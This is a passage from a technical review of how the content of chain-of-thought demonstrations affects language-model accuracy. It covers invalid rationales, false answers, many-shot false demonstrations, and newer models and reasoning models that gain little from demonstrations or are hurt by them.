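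| Intact | 54.5% | 37.0% | 63.8% |
| Invalid reasoning | 51.5% | 31.8% | 64.4% |
| Numbers incoherent | 50.4% | 33.5% | 65.8% |
| Words irrelevant | 51.8% | 20.4% | 64.9% |
| Numbers irrelevant | 47.2% | 21.2% | 64.6% |
| Words incoherent | 41.9% | 21.9% | 63.9% |
| Both incoherent | 31.0% | 24.1% | 64.2% |
| Both irrelevant | 16.2% | 16.4% | 64.5% |

Invalid reasoning lowered text-davinci-003's score by only 3 points, but irrelevant rationales removed nearly all of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Flan-PaLM scored about 64% under every change, even when the rationale in the demonstration about Leah's chocolates described Patricia's hair instead. Without any rationales in the prompt, it scored only 21.8%, so the demonstrations had a large effect by getting the model to write steps, but their content made no difference to how well it did so.

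Wang and colleagues explain this by what the models had already learned in training. The more a model has trained on a type of problem, the less it learns from the demonstrations. They also see a drawback. If someone wanted the model to write invalid reasoning and supplied eight examples of it, the model would have failed to follow the prompt.

### Greek letters in place of numbers

*Text and Patterns*, the first version of the study by Madaan and colleagues, appeared in September 2022, three months before the work on invalid steps. The final 2023 version mainly tests the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, but also covers PaLM-540B, GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) and Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code. The study changes one feature of the demonstrations at a time and leaves the test question unchanged. Madaan and colleagues call these prompts counterfactual because they show what the model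 would have done if that feature had been different.

They distinguish symbols, such as numbers, dates and names, from patterns, such as equations and fixed sentence structures. Besides GSM8K, they used three simpler tasks. In the sports task, the model judges whether a sentence like "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. In the date task, it works out a date, such as the date ten days ago, and in the sorting task, it puts a list of single-digit numbers in order. These are the main results for PaLM-62B, averaged over three orderings of the demonstrations.

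| Demonstrations | GSM8K | Sports | Dates | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 10.11% | 71.08% | 31.61% | 46.0% |
| Intact | 27.37% | 93.67% | 45.18% | 60.6% |
| Abstract symbols | 25.70% | 92.11% | 37.41% | 61.8% |
| Unusual symbols | 28.20% | 79.72% | 44.50% | 80.0% |
| Wrong patterns | 24.39% | 46.02% | 44.84% | 64.8% |
| Patterns only | 10.01% | 74.13% | 33.52% | 46.0% |

In a demonstration that uses abstract symbols in place of numbers, Leah has α chocolates and her sister has β. They eat λ, leaving π − λ = μ, and the demonstration gives μ as the answer. Using such demonstrations lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 1.67 points, a difference that could be due to chance. About 13% of the model's responses contained Greek letters, and over a third of those still reached the correct answer. The placeholder "ACTIVITY" in the sports task also made little difference, but replacing dates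 with "DATE" lowered accuracy by nearly 8 points.

The unusual symbols were decimals such as 3.3 cars, dates after the year 3000, two-digit numbers for sorting, and made-up athletes and activities. In one sports demonstration, juggling paper cups is part of basketball, and such prompts lowered accuracy on the sports task by 14 points. The apparent gain in sorting is uncertain because results varied widely with the order of the demonstrations. The appendix lists 91.2%, 66.4% and 86.8% for three runs with different orders.

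Wang and colleagues fairly objected that in most of the prompts in the first version of this work, the questions change along with the rationales, so the reasoning remains correct. For example, if Leah has α chocolates in the question, then α + β is still the right total. The Greek letters show that the model doesn't need particular numbers in its demonstrations, but they don't show whether it needs correct reasoning.

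### "3 + 2 = 7"

The prompts with wrong patterns contain false reasoning, but it is easy to misread what they test. An illustration at the start of the paper by Madaan and colleagues shows the car-park problem with the rationale "3 + 2 = 7" and the answer 7, which matches the false sum. The full GSM8K prompt in the appendix has the same false sum but gives the answer as 5. Its heading describes it as wrong maths with correct answers, and all eight demonstrations fit that description. Since the appendix lists the prompts used in the experiments, the published score presumably comes from the version in which the answers don't match the rationales.

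PaLM-62B solved 24.39% of the problems after demonstrations with wrong reasoning, compared with 27.37% after intact ones, a barely statistically significant loss. The other models showed no measurable loss. Codex scored 65.5% against 65.6%, PaLM-540B 63.5% against 60.8%, and GPT-3 52.4% against 46.9%. In both this experiment and the shuffled-answer experiment, the final number in the rationale differed from the stated answer, but only shuffling hurt GPT-3, cutting the same model's accuracy on MultiArith to 17.0%.

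The wording of the false rationales suggests why. In the appendix, the rationale for Leah's problem has 32 + 42 = 50, then 74 − 35 = 25, and gives 39 as the answer. The second step uses the correct sum, 74, instead of 50, and 39 is the correct result of 74 − 35. Only the numbers after the equals signs are wrong, and nothing later depends on them, so the rationale still sets up the right calculation and ends with the right answer. With shuffled answers, by contrast, the final number has no connection to the calculation or the question.

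These demonstrations are inconsistent only in a narrow sense. A model could learn from them how to set up a problem and continue from the correct values, which would be enough to solve the test problems. It might also have copied the false sums into its own rationales and still given correct answers, like the copier in the first section, and its accuracy would be the same.

The date task has a similar design. In one demonstration, today is 19 April 1969, and the rationale gives the next day as 20 March, but the stated answer is 20 April. Accuracy with these demonstrations was 44.84%, compared with 45.18% with intact ones.

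Accuracy on the sports task fell sharply when the demonstrations contained false facts. Madaan and colleagues assigned athletes and activities to randomly chosen sports, so that Jamal Murray, a basketball player, became a soccer player and "being perfect from the line" became part of soccer. The stated answer was yes, which is correct and also follows from the false facts. PaLM-62B's accuracy fell from 93.67% to 46.02%, well below its 71.08% with no rationales. Other tables in the paper give somewhat higher averages for this prompt, but all are close to chance for a yes-or-no question. Codex fell from 98.3% to 53.5%, and GPT-3 from 82.1% to 66.2%.

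In the sports task, a prompt ruined performance even though a printed example from it has an answer that matches its reasoning. In arithmetic, eight mismatched answers did almost no damage. Madaan and colleagues think the results differ because only some errors hide what the task is. A wrong sum is still recognizable as a sum, but when basketball players become soccer players, it is no longer clear that the model should compare the athlete's real sport with the activity's.

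Alternatively, the model may have understood the comparison but copied the false facts. If it assigned sports more or less at random and then answered according to whether they matched, it would be right about half the time. The low score would then be a sign that its answers depend heavily on its rationales. To test this, we would need to see how often its answers agreed with the sports it had written down.

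### Correct reasoning in the wrong form

In contrast, some of Madaan and colleagues' prompts gave correct reasoning that matched the answer, but in an unhelpful form. One reduced each rationale to a single equation, such as 32 + 42 − 35 = 39. PaLM-62B scored 10.01% on GSM8K with this prompt, no better than the 10.11% it scored without rationales.

After these demonstrations, the model also wrote a single equation. For a crocodile that grows 8 inches in 4 years, it calculated 13 years of growth as 8 × 13 = 104. With full rationales in the prompt, it first found that the crocodile grows 2 inches a year, and then answered 26. With the single-equation demonstrations, it also added up the animals in a pet shop with 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds when the question asked for the number of legs. *Text and Patterns* (2022) interprets such cases to mean that equations prompt the model to write useful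 text, which supplies the knowledge that the equations need.

Changing the word order had a similar effect. The researchers rewrote rationales in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "A basketball player, Jamal Murray is". Every fact remained true, but accuracy on the sports task dropped to 68.26%, slightly below the score without rationales. They attribute the drop to the model having to name the sport before it has written anything that could help identify it.

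In the sports task, PaLM-62B also gave answers that didn't follow from its stated facts when the demonstrations phrased the facts in varying ways. For example, it wrote that Robert Woods is a football player, that killing the powerplay is part of hockey, and that the sentence "Robert Woods killed the powerplay" was therefore plausible. Both facts are right, but the answer contradicts them. After intact demonstrations, the model added "not football" to the second fact and correctly answered no. The demonstrations with varied phrasing were logically consistent, so the model can produce a mismatch between facts and answer even when the prompt contains none.

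Madaan and colleagues also replaced each rationale with one from another demonstration, much as in the test with shuffled rationales. Accuracy on GSM8K was 2.98%, less than a third of the score without rationales. On MultiArith, by contrast, text-davinci-002 still scored 10 points higher with shuffled rationales than with the standard prompt.

### Illogical steps on harder tasks

Critics noted that these findings rested on a few fairly easy tasks. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) responded with a test on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which earlier models had done worse than the average human rater. They wrote three demonstrations for each task, with invalid steps but correct answers, and gave them to Codex.

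One task is to evaluate logical expressions such as "not ((not not True))". The invalid rationale drops one "not" on the grounds that English doesn't allow multiple negatives, then drops another for the same reason, which leaves "not True", or False. This is correct because removing two negatives doesn't change the value. In a date problem, the rationale goes from "tomorrow is 11/12/2019" to the claim that today is a year earlier, but still ends with the correct date.

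On average, prompts with valid rationales scored highest, those with invalid rationales scored slightly lower, and those with only answers scored lowest. The paper shows these averages only in a chart, so it's hard to say how much validity helped. Results varied a great deal between tasks, and no type of prompt did best on all of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues exaggerate when they describe the reasoning in their prompts as "completely illogical". The rationale for logical expressions begins by correctly explaining that brackets come first and that "not" takes priority over "and" and "or". Codex could have used that explanation and ignored the rest. The study tested only Codex, and its demonstrations all end in correct answers, so it also leaves the effect of a mismatch open.

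Preparing the prompts turned up errors in at least three that other researchers had published as valid. In one, −41 × −3 becomes −61 × −3 halfway through, and the result is given as 123, which is correct only for the original numbers. In another, someone who has returned to the starting point is listed as seven steps away. The third error is only a misspelt name. The model had done well with these prompts before anyone noticed the errors, which fits the other evidence that a few bad steps do little harm.

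### Teaching or reminding

Both main studies conclude that demonstrations remind a model of a task more than they teach it how to reason. In this view, the model learns to reason in training, and the prompt only shows what kind of response to give. The best evidence is that text-davinci-002 produced valid solutions after being shown eight invalid ones, so it can't have learned valid reasoning from the prompt. Flan-PaLM's insensitivity to every alteration also supports this view.

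The strength of this conclusion depends on what a model could still learn from the altered demonstrations. Wang and colleagues' invalid rationales don't show correct arithmetic, but they do show a model how to start from the numbers in the question, write a few calculations about the same objects, and report the last result. A model that already knows arithmetic needs little more. The studies are therefore good evidence that these models didn't learn valid inference from their demonstrations, but much weaker evidence about whether they learned to take the answer from the rationale, because the invalid demonstrations always took it from there.

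"Format" is also too vague a term for what the demonstrations supplied, because a single correct equation has a clear format and makes the task obvious, yet it didn't help PaLM-62B at all. The equations and the full rationales differed in how much they led the model to write before it answered, and in the crocodile problem that made the difference between an answer of 104 and one of 26. This suggests that part of the benefit comes through the model's own rationale, but the experiments altered only the prompt, so they can't isolate that effect. They also used at most eight demonstrations, while later work used up to 40 faulty ones.

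Models can make some use of validity when the prompt points it out. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, took five kinds of faulty rationale from Wang and colleagues, labelled them as wrong, and placed each beside a correct one. With four such demonstrations, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored between 76.0% and 80.2% on GSM8K, compared with 69.2% with only correct rationales. The contrast may have shown the model which mistakes to avoid, as the researchers believe. But the contrastive prompts also contained twice as many rationales, and the researchers didn't test a second correct rationale in place of the wrong one, so some of the gain could come from the extra text.

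A similar pattern holds when models are trained on worked solutions, which, unlike prompting, changes their parameters. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that models could learn from long rationales despite local mistakes and miscalculations, but that the overall structure had to be coherent for them to learn to check and revise their work.

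## False answers and false rationales as demonstrations multiply

The evidence that invalid reasoning does little harm came from prompts with at most eight demonstrations. Yang and colleagues tested whether this still holds with up to 40 demonstrations. They used four openly available models from 2024: Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5-32B. As in the 2022 shuffling experiment, the models always picked the most probable next token.

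### Two ways to falsify a demonstration

Yang and colleagues built two sets of faulty demonstrations for each of three tasks: GSM8K, Coin Flip and Date Understanding. One set had correct rationales but wrong answers, while the other had false rationales but correct answers. In Coin Flip, the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after some people have flipped it and others haven't. In Date Understanding, it must infer a date from a short description.

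| Task | False answer | False rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Coin Flip | "yes" becomes "no", and "no" becomes "yes" | "flipped" becomes "not flipped", and "is" becomes "not is" |
| Date Understanding | a random date replaces the correct one | the dates move 30 days later |
| GSM8K | a random number replaces the correct one | plus and minus trade places, and so do times and divided by |

The hand-written prompts of Wei and colleagues contain only a few demonstrations per task, so Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to produce 40 more for each task and altered those in the same way.

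The false answers break the same links as shuffled answers. The false rationales are harder to classify. In Leah's problem, swapping the operators gives the absurd steps 32 − 42 = 74 and 74 + 35 = 39, which still end in the stated answer, 39. If Yang and colleagues also recalculated the results, which they don't mention, the rationale would end in 25. In the date problems, the rationale should end 30 days later than the stated answer. In Coin Flip, a typical rationale counts the flips, notes whether the number is odd or even, and concludes which side is up. Writing "not flipped" garbles the start but can leave the count and the conclusion unchanged. The three tasks therefore differ in how far the false rationale contradicts the answer, which makes their results harder to compare.

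### From five demonstrations to forty

With four or five demonstrations, accuracy was nearly the same whether the demonstrations were intact, had false answers or had false rationales. The gaps widened with more demonstrations. At 40, false answers and false rationales each cut accuracy roughly in half on Date Understanding and GSM8K. False answers caused their sharpest decline on Coin Flip, where Yang and colleagues report that the model had begun to flip its answers systematically. False rationales left accuracy on that task fairly stable.

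Yang and colleagues plot these accuracies without printing the values, and the chart doesn't name the model. Their discussion attributes the flipping to an 8-billion-parameter model, which can only be Llama 3.1, but the number of points that "half" represents is still unclear. Elsewhere in the paper, with short hand-written rationales, the plain version scores 26.8% on GSM8K and the version trained to follow instructions scores 77.0%. Halving these scores would lower the first by about 13 points and the second by about 38.

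Some of the fall may also be unrelated to the faults. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 demonstrations with sound rationales. In models without special training for long reasoning, including Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on reasoning tasks was unstable and often fell as demonstrations were added. The order of the demonstrations also mattered more as their number grew. The right comparison for 40 faulty demonstrations is therefore 40 sound ones in the same order, but Yang and colleagues don't report that score as a number. Their larger prompts also used rationales from GPT-4, so the source of the demonstrations may have changed along with their number.

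These problems undermine the Coin Flip result less. If long prompts alone had hurt the model's performance, false rationales should have hurt it too.

### Do small models flip their answers?

The flipping contradicts *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, which concluded from classification tasks that small models don't follow flipped labels. As in those tests, accuracy clearly below 50% indicates flipping. A model that had been right 80% of the time would score 20% if it inverted every answer, but about 50% if it started guessing.

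Earlier evidence suggested that smaller models move in this direction. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 classification examples in which all texts of one class carried the same wrong label. With 40 examples, the accuracy of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) was 28 points lower than with correct labels. The gap was 15 points with random labels and 12 when half the labels were correct. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the particular wrong label that the examples implied twice as often after 40 examples as at the start, so it was learning the false rule as well as making more mistakes. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reports that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters can learn flipped labels.

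Other results suggest that flipped answers are harder to learn. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models that had only examples in the prompt struggled severely with flipped answers on a task of judging whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point. Kossen and colleagues found that models could learn flipped labels well enough to beat guessing, but remained much less certain of them than of ordinary labels, and more examples didn't seem to close the gap.

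Krishna Kumar concludes that small models can't flip their labels at all, partly because their semantic override rate was exactly zero. This rate counts predictions that match both the true label and its inverse, which no prediction can do, so it would be zero even for a model that flipped perfectly.

On Coin Flip, too, the model may still have been using its rationale when it flipped its answers. It might correctly work out that the coin is heads up and then write "no", as all the demonstrations have taught it to. Its answer would then be the opposite of the rationale's conclusion but still depend entirely on it. Alternatively, it might write a faulty rationale that leads to "no", or ignore the rationale and invert an answer it got directly from the question. Yang and colleagues don't report how often each of these happened.

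### Why a number can't be inverted

Yang and colleagues explain the difference between the tasks by the range of possible answers. With only two, the model can match every false demonstration by working out the answer and giving the opposite, and the same rule gives it an answer to a new question. In GSM8K, the false answers are random numbers. If the demonstrations pair a result of 6 with the answer 17, and a result of 5 with the answer 52, no rule determines what should follow a result of 39. The model can learn that the answer doesn't match the working, but not which wrong number to give.

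This explains the absence of systematic flipping, and the decoding method may help explain why accuracy falls more slowly. Suppose that, after many false demonstrations, a model gives a weight of 30% to reporting the result as usual and 70% to following the pattern in the prompt. On Coin Flip, the wrong answer then has a probability of 70%, so a model that always picks the most probable token gets every question wrong. On GSM8K, the 70% is divided among many numbers. If there are 100 of them, all equally likely, the correct number has a probability of 30.7% and each of the others only 0.7%, so the model still picks the correct one.

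Random answers cut accuracy on GSM8K by nearly half, although in this simple picture they would hardly lower it. The models must have either favoured particular wrong numbers, perhaps by copying them from the prompt, or written worse rationales. Copying is plausible, since Kossen and colleagues found that models give more weight to examples close to the test question. Sorting the wrong responses by type of error would have shown which happened.

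The false rationales need a different explanation. Yang and colleagues suggest that they didn't mislead the model on Coin Flip because the task has so few possible answers that the model could link the correct ones to certain patterns. That may be right, but the altered wording may also have left too much of the reasoning intact to do harm. In the date problems, a model that copied the 30-day shift and then reported the resulting date would be wrong every time. The halved accuracy there could mean that the model based its answers on its rationales, even though the answers in the demonstrations did not follow from theirs.

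### Habits from training against the pattern in the prompt

Yang and colleagues propose that habits from training compete with the pattern in the prompt. The habits dominate when there are few demonstrations, so a few faulty ones do little harm. As more accumulate, the pattern becomes the stronger influence.

They support the first half of this with another experiment, in which the models solved GSM8K problems after seeing demonstrations from unrelated tasks, such as judging sentences about sport. The models still did arithmetic suited to the question, but they used more linking words such as "so" and "therefore", as the demonstrations did. Some of the unrelated prompts worked almost as well as the mathematical one and much better than no demonstrations. So a few examples could change the style of the rationale without changing the kind of problem the model tried to solve.

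Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe such a competition mathematically. In their model, the log-odds that a language model follows the pattern in its prompt instead of its usual behaviour are

b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples. The term b is the starting preference, which is negative if training favours the usual behaviour. γ measures how strongly the examples count, and α makes each further example add less than the one before. When the sum is zero, the starting preference and the examples balance each other. Near that point, a few more examples can change behaviour a lot.

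With made-up values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of following the prompt is 12% after 4 demonstrations, 50% after 16 and 91% after 40. This model would look robust in a test with four demonstrations, even though it would usually follow the false pattern with 40.

Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts whose examples answered yes-or-no questions in the character of, for instance, a psychopath. The formula's predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. They found a similar pattern with flipped sentiment labels. These results make the proposed mechanism credible for Coin Flip, although none of the prompts contained rationales. The mechanism fits the random numbers in GSM8K less well, because they give the model no alternative answer to adopt. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that the error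 in inferring a task from a chain-of-thought prompt shrinks exponentially as examples are added. Their theorem has the same limit, since a model could infer a task from inverted coin flips but not from random answers.

There is also some evidence of the competition inside models. Halawi and colleagues read off the answer a model would give after each layer. Correct and false examples led to similar answers in the early layers, but in later layers accuracy improved with correct examples and dropped with false ones. Disabling five components in GPT-J that attended to earlier labels and copied them closed an average of 39% of the accuracy gap between correct and false examples, with almost no loss when the examples were correct. The model seems to have been moving toward the usual answer before the copied labels overrode it.

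### Eight demonstrations in 2022

The number of demonstrations can't be the whole explanation, because text-davinci-002 dropped to 17.0% on MultiArith after eight demonstrations with shuffled answers, only a few more than the four or five that had almost no effect in the newer experiment. Models may well differ in how many false demonstrations it takes to change their answers, and text-davinci-002 was unusually likely to follow flipped labels. But that tendency doesn't explain the drop, because shuffled numbers, like random ones, provide no rule to follow.

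Eight false examples can be enough to mislead a newer small model too. When Krishna Kumar inverted the labels on sentiment tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 5 to 10 points with one example and more than 40 with eight. Those prompts had no rationales. A sound rationale just before the answer might make a model less likely to switch to a false answer, but that would make the 2022 result even more surprising. Settling this would require varying the number of false answers while keeping the model, problems and demonstrations otherwise the same.

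### What fluctuating token probabilities measure

In a case study, Yang and colleagues also measured the model's confidence as it wrote. They recorded the probability of each token it chose after demonstrations that were intact, had false answers or had false rationales, and smoothed the values into a curve. The probabilities stayed fairly steady after intact demonstrations and fluctuated more after faulty ones. The researchers took the greater fluctuation as a sign that the model had "detected incorrect reasoning or misleading information".

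A model can become less certain without detecting a mistake. Kossen and colleagues found that random labels tend to make predictions less certain, as one would expect of any learner that estimates probabilities from noisy examples. After 40 arbitrary answers, a wide spread of probabilities for the next answer is reasonable, and the model can produce it without comparing any answer with its rationale.

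Probabilities also vary for reasons unrelated to errors. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that most tokens in ordinary rationales are highly predictable, and that the uncertain minority are often connectives such as "however" or "thus". *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of the highly uncertain tokens help to plan the solution, and that many reflect different ways to phrase the same thing. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) shows mathematically that the usual measure of uncertainty combines the choice of connective with the choice of content. In its example, the position with the higher overall uncertainty has one-sixteenth as much uncertainty about content. The three prompts in the case study could lead to differently worded responses, so some of the fluctuation may come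 from the wording. A better test would compare the token probabilities of one fixed response after each prompt.

Even when an error is detectable in a model's internal activity, it may not show in the model's token probabilities. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong results in earlier steps of arithmetic problems and tried to detect them from the models' internal activity and from the probabilities of the tokens they wrote next. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, simple classifiers trained on the internal activity scored above 0.98 for all five models, including Llama 3.1 8B. None of the reported measures based on token probabilities exceeded 0.70, and several were no better than guessing. With one reasoning model, the text written after an error was less uncertain than that written after correct steps.

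*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that internal activity predicted, with a score of 0.95, whether a rationale was correct, while the models' confidence ratings were 4.55 out of 5 for wrong rationales and 4.87 for correct ones. So Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity may have contained some trace of the faults in its demonstrations, but the fluctuating probabilities aren't good evidence of this.

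## Newer models that disregard the demonstrations

Flan-PaLM solved about 64% of GSM8K problems in 2022 whatever its demonstrations contained. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) argues that strong models now normally behave this way in mathematics and tend to ignore demonstrations altogether.

The experiments covered Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, Gemma 2, Ministral 8B, and two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. Besides GSM8K, they used MATH, a set of 5,000 high-school competition problems. Every prompt, with or without demonstrations, included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box (a typesetting command that frames a result). Because of this instruction, the demonstrations had less to add than in the prompts of Wei and colleagues, where only the demonstrations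 led the model to write steps.

### The scoring fault

On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B scored 95.75% with eight demonstrations and 91.58% with none, but Cheng and colleagues traced the difference to the scoring. OpenCompass, the evaluation software they used, takes the last number in a response as the answer. If a response gives the correct answer of 6 trees planted, with the 6 in a box, and then says that the grove now has 21, the software takes 21 as the answer and marks it wrong. Demonstrations that end with "So the answer is 6" lead the model to end the same way, so the last number is more often the model's answer.

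The researchers changed the software to read the number in the box. The table shows the effect on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-72B.

| Test and version | Eight demonstrations | None, original scoring | None, corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, instruction-trained | 95.75% | 91.58% | 95.83% |
| GSM8K, plain | 90.52% | 84.69% | 90.27% |
| MATH, instruction-trained | 81.30% | 81.64% | |
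| MATH, plain | 75.82% | 70.60% | |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the correction raised the instruction-trained model's score by 56 problems, and its scores with the two prompts now differ by one problem.

That first comparison was slightly biased against the demonstrations, because only the prompt without them got the corrected scoring. Cheng and colleagues then applied the corrected scoring to all prompts and used seven methods, including random choice, to pick eight demonstrations from the training data. With the stronger models, accuracy was mostly no better than without demonstrations. When they varied the number of demonstrations, one method did better on GSM8K in a few cases, by around 0.2 points.

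They also masked parts of the demonstrations with "xxx" while keeping the original scoring. Accuracy fell as they masked the questions, then the answers as well, and finally the closing phrase, which returned it to the level without demonstrations. Keeping only "So the answer is" still improved accuracy over using no demonstrations. Since the original scoring penalized unusual endings, this is fairly direct evidence that the models learned from the demonstrations how to end a response.

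### Garbled demonstrations

Cheng and colleagues ran a further test with Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, in which they replaced half of the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word with "XXX". They corrupted both ordinary demonstrations and longer ones written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1.

In one of the longer demonstrations, Kalinda adds 4 pieces a minute to a 360-piece puzzle and her mother adds half as many, so they finish in an hour. After the word shuffle, the rationale contains strings such as "minute hours sum 4 to so minutes".

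In most cases the corruption did little harm. The 72B model sometimes scored slightly higher with half the tokens replaced than with intact demonstrations. The paper shows these scores only in a chart, so it's hard to say exactly how much each of the three models' scores fell. By contrast, in 2022 text-davinci-002 often wrote its own sentences out of order when the sentences in its demonstrations were out of order.

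But nonsense is an easier test than shuffled questions, rationales or answers. Unlike shuffled answers, a row of "XXX" contains no false relation that a model could copy. Cheng and colleagues didn't test readable but wrong demonstrations, which the Qwen models might have followed, as Llama 3.1 8B did on Coin Flip.

### Weaker models

Llama 2 7B, Qwen 7B and the small Llama 3.2 1B still gained clearly from demonstrations under the corrected scoring. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without them. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B is smaller than the two older 7B models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have seen so many step-by-step solutions in training that a few more add nothing.

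Their general conclusion, that demonstrations don't improve the reasoning of strong models, is partly circular, because an appendix defines a strong model as one that does better without demonstrations than with them. By that definition the plain Qwen2.5-72B is weak on MATH, because demonstrations raised its score there by 5 points. The informative finding is that many recent models, including quite small ones, do better without demonstrations on school mathematics.

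### Are the demonstrations really ignored?

Some of the paper's own results count against the word "ignore". Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same accuracy on GSM8K with eight demonstrations as with none, but adding them changed the outcome on 183 problems, or 14% of the test. It got 92 problems wrong only without demonstrations, 91 only with them, and 91 both times. The model always picked the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. It still may not have learned anything from the demonstrations, because any extra text might change its choice between tokens with similar probabilities.

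Outside mathematics, the effect was large and harmful for instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models on CommonsenseQA and on reading comprehension from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

| Task | Demonstrations | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | None | 79.85% | 84.60% | 84.93% |
| CommonsenseQA | Seven | 25.14% | 48.57% | 81.24% |
| LSAT reading | None | 71.75% | 83.64% | 84.24% |
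| LSAT reading | A few | 3.72% | 15.99% | 36.92% |

Cheng and colleagues attribute the losses to repetitive or illogical responses. LSAT questions have five options, so a score of 3.72% is far below the 20% expected from guessing, and most of those responses can't have contained a usable answer. Whatever the cause, a model that ignored its demonstrations would have scored the same in both rows.

Models can also benefit from a demonstration that closely matches the problem. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) gave 14 models altered versions of MATH problems along with one worked example, either the original problem or a random one from the same category. The original helped more in 27 of 28 comparisons. On the lightly altered problems, GPT-4o scored 77.06% with the original and 63.08% with a random example. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gap was under 2 points. Demonstrations may therefore have unusually little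 effect on the Qwen2.5 family, which Cheng and colleagues used for their corruption test.

They also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it generates the next one. For one randomly chosen GSM8K problem, they charted the weights in one attention head (one of many units that work in parallel) in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. The head gave low weights to the demonstrations and high weights to the instruction and the test question.

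This is weak evidence. Low weights add up over a long text, so 1,000 tokens with a weight of 0.0003 each would together receive 30% of the attention. Information from the demonstrations could also have entered the later tokens in earlier layers. An appendix charts the other layers but averages over all the heads in each, which can hide a few that matter. Halawi and colleagues removed a good part of the harm from false labels in GPT-J by disabling only five heads. A better test would be to block attention to the demonstrations and check whether the answer changes.

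### Why a null result says nothing about the model's own rationale

Suppose that some model really does ignore its demonstrations when it solves arithmetic problems. The demonstrations X then drop out of both factors in the equation from the first section:

P(r, a | X, q) = P(r | q) · P(a | q, r)

Changing X can't affect the right-hand side, so shuffling has no effect. This holds for both the imaginary calculator and a model whose answer is fixed before it writes anything and isn't influenced by its steps. Because the null result is certain in both cases, it isn't evidence for one over the other.

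The results with garbled demonstrations therefore don't show that rationales are unimportant to Qwen2.5's answers. Cheng and colleagues asked for steps in every prompt, and the models wrote them. None of their experiments compared these responses with answers given without steps, or altered a rationale that a model had written. By contrast, *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) reports that inserting mathematical errors into the reasoning reduced small models' accuracy by 50 to 60%.

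Checking first that intact demonstrations make a difference may not fix the shuffling method, because shuffled ones might affect accuracy even when intact ones don't. Intact demonstrations agree with what the model does anyway, whereas shuffled ones conflict with it. A fall in accuracy would then show only that the model had picked up the false pattern.

### Demonstrations that mislead reasoning models

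Reasoning models, which have extra training to write long rationales before they answer, often do worse with demonstrations, so DeepSeek evaluated its R1 model without any. One possible reason is that the usual demonstrations are too simple for such models. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this with rationales that R1 wrote for problems chosen to resemble each test question. They gave these rationales to three Qwen3 models and to two smaller models trained on R1's output.

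Accuracy fell for all five models, and it fell further with more demonstrations. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the smaller drops amount to a few problems at most. But accuracy also fell by 4 to 8% with three demonstrations on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

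Wang, Liang and colleagues blame two faults: the models copied steps from similar problems, and they failed to carry over the useful strategy. In their example of copying, the demonstration splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to around 18. The test question asks about numbers made of the same digits and divisible by 22, and the model stated that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions both add up to 18. The researchers call this a misapplied shortcut. The model did skip the argument, but its statement is true if each digit appears once, because the digits then total 36 and divisibility by 11 forces both sums to be 18.

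Their example of failed transfer looks more like harmful copying. The demonstration forbids two neighbours from being together. The test question forbids only three occupied chairs in a row, but the model solved it as if no two occupied chairs could be adjacent.

The most useful experiment for separating the two effects in the equation removes the demonstration before the model answers. The model writes its rationale with a demonstration in the prompt. The researchers then delete the demonstration, and the model answers from the question and the rationale alone. This replaces P(a | X, q, r) with P(a | q, r) and leaves the first factor unchanged. Accuracy was higher than with the ordinary prompt but lower than without demonstrations. So some of the harm seems to arise after the model has finished its rationale, when it could still copy from the demonstration, and the rest presumably comes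 from worse rationales.

Demonstrations can still help these models indirectly. In a longer procedure, the model first compares the example with the test question, notes which techniques carry over, and then solves the problem using only those notes. This procedure raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME from 34% to 48%.

### Rationales that get in the way

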